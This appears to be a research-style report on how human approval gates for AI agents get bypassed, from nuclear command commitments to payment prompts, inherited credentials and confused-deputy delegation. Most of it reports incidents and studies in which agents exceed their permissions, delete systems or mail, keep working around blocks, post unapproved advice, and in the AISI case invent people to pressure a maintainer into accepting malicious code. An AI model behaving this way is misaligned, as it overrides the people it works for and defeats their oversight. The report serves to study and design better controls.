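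By Milley's account, he ensured a consultation but added no approver; by the book's, he nearly gave himself a veto. Neither man had the legal power to block an order, so the check would have worked only if officers holding a valid order stopped to phone first. The president could also have dismissed either of them.

An informal veto is itself a way around the designated approver, in this case the elected president, even if many people will be glad that somebody was watching in those weeks. Nobody voted for the veto, no court or committee could review its use, and a successor with worse judgment could claim the same power. The need for it is a better reason to change the law than to rely on the next general to intervene.

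### Commitments on AI and nuclear use

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. They say the Pentagon currently gives low priority to putting AI into nuclear operations, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of command networks.

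The agreement covers the decision itself but not the warning that prompts it or the options a leader chooses from, and AI may well be used for these first. In *Nukes and AI*, a podcast hosted by Schneider, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss how AI could enter early warning and decision support, and why the agreement is only a starting point. If an AI model reported an attack, recommended a response and left the president six minutes to answer, he would still be in control in the sense of the 2024 joint statement, but he would have little basis for refusing. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review went further than the joint statement by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

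American legislation adds only limited protection. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That policy supports the requirement that two officers turn their keys, but it carries no penalty, and a later Congress or president could drop it. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control did not become law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility in military AI in June 2026, and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported in November that neither had passed.

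Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, China, Russia and the US were discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Fakti.bg in *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. Russia was wary of formal restrictions that might reduce its freedom of action. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It gave no time frame, and the leaders announced no arms-control commitments, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

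The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" is a weaker condition than having control. China's public version was looser still and did not mention military decisions in particular. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Xinhua news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

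If Hoffman's account of Perimeter is right, three people in a bunker would decide whether to launch, so a human would be involved and arguably in control. Perimeter could therefore satisfy both the 2024 statement and Bessent's formula, even though it was built to bypass almost the entire chain of command. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The US-China AI dialogue announced in September would be an obvious place to settle this. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also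 calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

At present nobody outside a government can verify that it is keeping such a promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Foreign governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see what software advises the people inside. Foreign inspectors could watch two officers turn their keys without learning how the order came about. Even Soviet insiders disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was.

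New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements in either field. But support for a binding rule appears limited. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source, reports that no nuclear-armed state backed a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command.

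For now the commitments rest mainly on self-interest, because few leaders want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. That interest weakens when a leader expects to die before he can respond, as Soviet planners did, or when he thinks an automatic threat will frighten his opponents more than one controlled by people. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the second possibility on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the strike, and others read that an automated system would launch it if it detected NATO intervening.

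Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of the work, reports that the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons when the threat was automated. The members of parliament were about 9% more likely to favour backing down from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their view, and a survey does not closely reproduce a crisis. Still, the result gives a government a reason to remove its own human approver or to pretend that it has, and its opponents could not tell which without verification.

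## Why an approval prompt may not cover everything an AI agent can do

Few AI agents work under a control as strict as the one on a Minuteman crew, which can't launch its missiles without a code that comes with the order. In most products, the approval gate is a prompt on a screen, and whether the agent can bypass it depends on what else its credentials allow it to do.

### From a proposal to a payment

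In the example of the $14,000 bill, the model has read the supplier's email and a list of the tools it may use. It writes a short structured request that names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount. The request is only text and does nothing by itself. The harness reads it, finds that the amount is above $10,000, and shows the finance officer a prompt. After she clicks approve, the harness sends a transfer order to the bank with a credential, which is a token that the bank issued to the company. The bank checks that the token is valid for transfers and moves the money.

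Nothing in that order depends on the officer's click. If the agent can run any other program that sends the bank this token, it can bypass her approval, even though the prompt works correctly whenever it appears.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares six places where a developer could put the check, from right beside the model to the service that receives the call. A check near the model has the most information about the task, but misses any call that takes a different path. A check at the service catches every call that arrives there, but often its only information is who holds the credential. In the purchasing example, the harness can show the officer the bill and the email that came with it. The bank can refuse the transfer but can't tell whether the bill is a duplicate. A good design therefore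 has to connect the harness, which is the best place to judge the payment, with the bank, which is the best place to stop it.

Approval prompts also cover different things in different products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 agent systems and found that most ask for approval of single commands or calls. For example, Claude Code asks before each shell command, and ChatGPT Actions asks before each call to an outside service. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks for approval of a plan and again when the code is ready for review. A prompt before every shell command does not by itself cover what the same agent does in a web browser.

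An agent may get around the prompt without trying to, if the first tool that works is one the prompt doesn't cover.

### Permissions inherited from a person

The easiest way to give an agent access to a company's systems is to let it use an employee's permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) presents this as a practical advantage, since an assistant can inherit an employee's rights to documents and the organisation doesn't have to write its access policy again. But an employee's permissions cover her whole job, and her employer relies on her judgment not to misuse them. Suppose the purchasing agent runs under the finance director's login, and the bank lets him release up to $50,000 alone. The bank will then accept the agent's $14,000 transfer as if he had made it, because the $10,000 limit exists only in the harness.

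The bank may not even be able to tell whether the agent or the director made a payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users in ways outside services can't detect, for instance by operating a website through a browser. The bank's records would show that the director made the payment. Surapani and colleagues found that in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents, each call identifies the agent's role but not the person it is working for. A bank would need both identities to enforce a rule that the agent may pay a large bill only on behalf of someone entitled to pay it.

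### The Kiro incident

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. Such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't have to get it this time. Employees also described a second outage, involving the Amazon Q Developer tool. A senior employee called the outages "small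 but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected the story in a public statement, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

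Amazon also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack pointed out that the company had not said who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access by agents.

The two accounts assign blame differently, but they are compatible on how the deletion became possible. A role had permission to delete the environment, and the systems that carried out the deletion did not also require a colleague's approval. The newspaper's sources described this as an agent with an operator's permissions and no second approval, while Amazon described it as a role with too many permissions. If one badly configured role could bypass the colleague's approval, the requirement depended on every role being configured correctly. Amazon's remark that a person could have made the same mistake by hand supports this reading, because it means that anyone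 using that role could have deleted the environment without a colleague's approval.

Kiro's own approval prompt would not have involved the second person normally required, because it would have gone to the engineer running Kiro, who would be approving a change made on their own behalf. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked before deleting anything, although the senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

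There is little evidence on whether AI made the outage more likely. Amazon said it had seen no sign that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live system by hand, and that informal check is lost when the agent chooses the method. Wider use also creates more chances for a misconfigured role to cause damage, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. In March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that internal documents had linked the problems to the company's AI initiatives. Those incidents were in a different part of Amazon, so they don't establish what happened in December.

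### Tools with overlapping effects

A company can easily notice that its purchasing agent has both a payment card and access to the bank account, but other overlaps are harder to see. Suppose the accounting program uses its own access to the account to pay every bill marked "due" at the end of the day. The agent has a tool for updating bills, which the harness classifies as harmless record-keeping. If the agent marks the $14,000 bill as due, the money leaves that evening and the officer never gets a prompt, because the prompt is attached to the payment tool. Surapani and colleagues note that checks built around a single tool don't detect that tool's hidden side effects.

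General-purpose tools can do almost anything that more specific tools can. An agent with a web browser can reach the bank's website regardless of the company's rules for the payment tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which providers sign tool descriptions that state which permissions each tool needs. These descriptions help people judge what they are connecting, but the services still have to enforce the limits.

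The set of tools also grows. If a company approves an agent to read calendars and somebody later connects it to email or payments, the agent can do much more without anyone changing its code. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each new tool to trigger a fresh approval of the agent. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one common connection standard. Each added tool can raise u, the chance in the earlier calculation that a requester finds a route with no approver on it, even if the officer and her prompt stay the same.

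### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its authority even when every permission check runs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

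The operating system did check the write, so the system met the requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, at least for that file. But it checked only the compiler's permission, and the user who had chosen the file had none. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose. Finding the fault beforehand would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

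Tymshare first let programs switch explicitly between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a thing and carry permission to use it. The user would hand over a capability for his output file instead of typing its name. He could not hand over one for the billing file because he had none.

An AI agent can end up in the compiler's position when another agent hands it work. Suppose the purchasing agent can't pay large bills, but the payroll agent can pay anything. If the payroll agent sends $14,000 to the supplier at the purchasing agent's request, the finance officer's prompt never appears, because the order comes from another harness with another credential. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are particularly prone to this because their developers generally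 don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent with access to look up everyone's salary. The paper concludes that the agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That would protect the salaries, but the agent could still do everything its user can. It would not have helped at AWS, where the agent had the operator's permissions and those were too broad. Allowing only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take would avoid both problems, if somebody keeps both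 sets of permissions narrow.

Restrictions can also get lost between agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential, even though nobody lifted the restriction. Hardy could have traced his problem through fixed code, but a model works out what to do each time from whatever text it has been given.

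Stopping the first agent may not stop the work either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after their supervising agent is shut down. A finance officer who switched off the purchasing agent would probably assume that its payments had stopped, even if agents it supervised were still making them.

### Approved steps and an unapproved result

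Even when a harness asks for approval at every step, the user may not have consented to the outcome. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. In its example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier, which the prompt doesn't show.

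In a test of how well people catch such cases, 80 volunteers, split into four groups of 20, each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some breaches were visible in the request itself, and others depended on earlier steps. The group that saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of events. The last group saw the same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2%, but with groups this small, the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance.

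Even with the full log, people approved 29 of 80 requests whose problem lay in earlier steps, compared with 10 of 40 whose problem was visible in the request. These percentages are a poor estimate of q, the approver's error rate, in a real company, because the volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and because forbidden requests do not make up half of real requests. The steady improvement with more information is more persuasive, and suggests that many of the wrong approvals under the conventional prompt came from missing information, which training the approver would not supply.

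Technical checks on combined effects are also immature. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms on whether they limit what an agent can achieve by combining permitted actions. Two did so partially and eight not at all. A company may allow an agent to read a confidential file and to send an email, but it can forbid the combination only if something keeps track of both actions.

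### An instruction that got lost

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval, but it lost that instruction and began deleting her email. In posts from February 2026, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), she explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The shortened version left out her instruction.

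A gate in the harness would have blocked each deletion until Yue approved it, whatever had happened to the conversation. Surapani and colleagues do not count any instruction to a model as an enforcement point, but they think training models to follow instructions is useful because it reduces how often a model proposes unauthorised actions.

The arrangement had also looked reliable because, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had used it on a small test inbox for weeks. The agent had waited while it had the instruction to do so, but the test did not show what it would do without that instruction. Yue called relying on the arrangement a "rookie mistake". She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find beforehand, but could not say whether she had missed one.

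OpenClaw users can require approval prompts before the agent runs commands on their own machines. According to its documentation, these commands run without prompts by default, and this is intentional. It is unclear which setting Yue used. Even without a prompt, a login that could read messages but not delete them would have been enough for an agent whose job was to make suggestions.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told her it had saved to its memory a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than an instruction in a conversation, but it is still text that the model has to receive and follow.

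### A colleague who acts on the answer

An agent can also cause harm through someone else's permissions without handing work to another program. In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours employees could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest level of severity.

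Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton argued that the agent had only answered a question. The employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer said so, and could have avoided the problem by making other checks.

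Clayton is right that the agent changed no access settings, and a person could have given the same bad advice. But a rule that sorts an agent's actions by the damage each could do directly would probably let a forum post through, since a post changes no settings and its author can delete it. The damage happened when the employee used their own permissions to follow the advice. In the purchasing example, the agent might post that the $14,000 bill is correct and due today, and a clerk who can release payments might then pay it.

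What the employee knew also matters. A footer can show that a bot wrote an answer, but not whether the engineer using the bot had read it. If the engineer had reviewed the answer first, he might have tested it or noticed the mistake, though he had asked the agent for help and may not have known enough to catch it. Deleting the post after the change was made would not have closed the access, because the change no longer depended on the agent.

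## What AI agents do when an action is blocked or needs permission

If the bank refuses the purchasing agent's $14,000 transfer, the agent can stop and report back, ask the finance officer what to do, or pay some other way, perhaps with the company card. Another way to pay is often available because agents' credentials tend to allow more than their approval prompts cover. Nobody has published counts of how often agents do each of these in ordinary use. The closest evidence is an experiment on how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing stops them.

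### Asking before acting

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. The tasks cover areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more specific actions that would exceed it. An agent oversteps if it takes any of those actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a code error and lets it consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but it oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account.

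Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did the tasks in three harnesses. In each harness, they did every task twice, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Higher reasoning effort lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it for Claude Sonnet 5, and made almost no difference overall. Agents that finished the task overstepped about as often as agents in general.

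The researchers deliberately left the forbidden route open, so 19.2% is not the rate at which agents get past an approval gate. It also measures only part of u, the chance that an agent finds and uses a route with no approver on it. The experiment supplied the route, so agents only had to use it.

A simulated user was available throughout each run and would refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed. Agents asked this user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent had asked, after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not be the cause, since some tasks may make it easier both to notice a limit and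 to respect it.

Agents also tended to ask too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both took a forbidden action and asked the user a question, it asked nothing until after the first forbidden action, when the user could at best limit the damage.

### Persisting after a refusal or a failure

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company was testing internally. OpenAI reports that earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. It worked around technical restrictions at least twice, once to publish results outside the company and once while seeking other systems' private solutions to a problem.

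The new model may have behaved differently from earlier ones partly because it was more capable. OpenAI says that on the task where the new model published its results, earlier models were less persistent, found no weakness in the restriction and gave up on publishing. The new model found a weakness after an hour. An agent that gives up may have accepted the restriction or failed to get past it, and the record of its actions can look much the same either way. If the earlier models stopped because they couldn't get past the restriction, more capable ones will stop less often unless developers train them to accept a refusal. OpenAI gives no counts for either generation.

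OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole history of a task, rather than only single steps, and can pause the session and ask the user to look. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every action they missed was of low severity. This is some evidence that the safeguards work on the kinds of failure OpenAI used to build them. But OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work.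 It also warns that the model would not necessarily repeat the same bad action in a replay. And the test could not show how the safeguards would handle kinds of failure that had not yet occurred.

OpenAI itself graded the missed cases "low severity", but some were more serious than that phrase suggests. In one, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. OpenAI says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

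An agent may also look for another route when an action fails without anyone having refused it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic check that reviews each action in place of a person and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the check blocked inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

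The upload failed because of a technical fault, but the internal drive had also kept the report inside the company. Using the public site would have been a reasonable way to deliver the file, but it would have leaked the report. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake if the bank's website went down and it paid the $14,000 with the company card, since no one would have approved the payment even though no one had refused it.

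Anthropic mentions no obstacle in its other two examples. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude moved to grant a role with full administrative control, which would have let the recipient do almost anything in the account without a further permission check. Anthropic says that in all three cases Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user before continuing.

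Claude Code's design relies on such second attempts, because a risky command often has a harmless equivalent and an agent that gave up at every block would be of little use. In an October update, Anthropic explained that the check blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Until then, the check has to classify each new attempt correctly. If it wrongly allows one harmful attempt in ten, and the agent makes up to three independent attempts at the same harmful result, the chance that one gets through is about 27%. The chance would be lower if the agent's later attempts are usually safer, as Anthropic says they are.

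### Putting pressure on the approver

When an agent can proceed only through a person, it may try to persuade that person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this in July 2026 during hacking exercises in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

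Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. It took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, so the conditions differed from those of the products on sale.

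In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where a maintainer had to approve changes proposed by outsiders. The agent invented several people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

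An agent can deceive an approver instead of going around her. If a company closes every route around the finance officer, an agent still trying to get the bill paid needs her approval, so the company depends more heavily on her judgment. The maintainer had one suspicious change to consider, whereas an officer with forty bills to read might have accepted a convincing message from a supplier who didn't exist.

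### Why agents carry on

An agent may go past a limit because its instructions conflict, it has lost track of the limit, or it misjudges its authority. It may also know about the limit and deliberately get around it. Evidence supports all four possibilities, some more strongly than others.

OpenAI's model published its results partly because its instructions conflicted. Its user had told it to post them only to an internal chat, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for entrants to post theirs on GitHub. The conflict explains why the model thought it should publish, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction designed to prevent outside access. That restriction was a strong hint that the company meant the user's instruction to take priority, and the model could have asked which one to follow.

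OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within limits for longer. This is good evidence that forgetting causes some failures. Forgetting also seems to explain what happened in Summer Yue's inbox, where the software dropped her instruction to wait for approval. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That answer is weak evidence, because her question repeated the instruction and a model can write a plausible confession from that alone. Forgetting is less likely to explain most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, which were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, although some of the tasks included enough material that an agent could lose track of an early instruction.

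Those runs mostly point to poor judgment about authority. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the task contained planted text meant to trick them, and in 23.5% when it contained only ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, an urgent item next to the assigned one, or a permitted route with more steps than an available shortcut. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained to avoid harm may therefore still not recognise that a harmless action needs permission.

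An agent that oversteps on a task is also likely to do so again on the same task. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. We would expect this repetition if agents had misread their authority rather than merely slipped. But Zhang and colleagues don't report results for each kind of pressure, so we can't tell which misreadings are most common. In some cases the limit itself was unclear. When a user asked an agent to send a list of performance dates and the agent added venues and ticket types, a human judge thought it had overstepped but an AI judge did not.

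It is hardest to dispute that an agent avoided a check deliberately when the agent says so. While getting past one check, OpenAI's model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was acting to circumvent it. METR, a research organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, has collected other examples in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The report lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of them involved both exceeding its task and some deception. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the record, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all.

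METR's collection of 44 cases can't show how common deliberate avoidance is compared with honest mistakes, because METR selected cases that clearly conflicted with the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests. METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents that an AI agent searched, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR included a public case only if the source described it in enough detail, and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. An AI model graded how serious each case was.

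The AISI incident is harder to classify. AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive people. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. When someone publicly challenged its code, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it at least understood that the activity looked suspicious. AISI could not say at first whether the agent knew its targets were real.

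In October AISI tested this by editing the agent's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would do harm and then went ahead. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always concluded that the target was simulated. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards whatever allows the task to continue. Anthropic also identified biased reasoning as a recurring problem in a separate review of incidents in its own tests. These findings weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 did not know the target was real, because adding that fact to its summary did not reduce the attacks. They also make it harder to separate misjudgment from deliberate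 avoidance, since biased reasoning that leads a model to ignore a limit has elements of both.

The attack depended on the model as well as the situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the exercise from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, their restraint may not carry over to ordinary work.

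Agents probably commit most of the small oversteps, such as an unrequested forum reply, because they misjudge what they are authorized to do. Some persistence after a block can have the same cause, if an agent mistakes a restriction for a fault and tries to fix it, much as Claude did with the failed upload. But misjudged authority can't explain why an agent would recognize a check and announce that it is getting past it. A clearer instruction might prevent the unrequested reply, but is unlikely to stop an agent that knowingly bypasses a check.

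### Why there is no single rate for ordinary use

A combined rate for these two sets of results would depend mainly on how many runs each team did, and would count an unwanted forum reply the same as an attack on a real software project. Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues and in 10 runs at AISI, which makes 1,325 out of 6,986, or 19.0%. That is almost the experiment's own rate, because it had 56 times as many runs.

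The other sources don't give a usable total for calculating a rate. Anthropic describes three prevented actions without saying how many sessions they came from. It reports that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful, unrequested action, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check, but it examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published assessments of its own models, but this may mean only that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors.

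To estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, we need to know how often ordinary tasks tempt or block them and what they do when that happens. Zhang and colleagues built some pressure into every task. Nobody has measured how many ordinary tasks contain comparable pressure, but if one in twenty does, their 19.2% would become about 1% of all tasks, and if half do, about 10%. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, the automatic check denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but this is one customer, and the figure does not include what Claude did after each denial.

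Test conditions can also raise or lower the measured rate. AISI's tests had open internet access, disabled filters and some misconfigured tasks, which probably made unsanctioned actions more likely than in an office. The Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon experiment used short runs, which probably missed failures that take longer to develop. OpenAI's model, for example, needed an hour to get past one restriction.

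AI companies could close much of this gap by having their software record and count each refusal, failed action and request for approval, along with what the agent did next. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, METR called for companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An estimate for ordinary use would also need to include cases in which the agent was refused and stopped.

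## When users switch approvals off or stop reading them

Many users turn off approval requirements themselves because they are tired of being asked. When an agent bypasses these requirements, the user usually doesn't know.

Suppose the company lowers its approval threshold from $10,000 to $50, and the finance officer now gets 200 requests a day. One in a thousand is harmful, or about one every five working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take an hour and forty minutes a day, nearly all of it on harmless ones. If she clicks approve without reading, she will still be right 99.9% of the time, and she may not learn for months that she approved a harmful request. This is how approval fatigue sets in, even for someone who isn't lazy.

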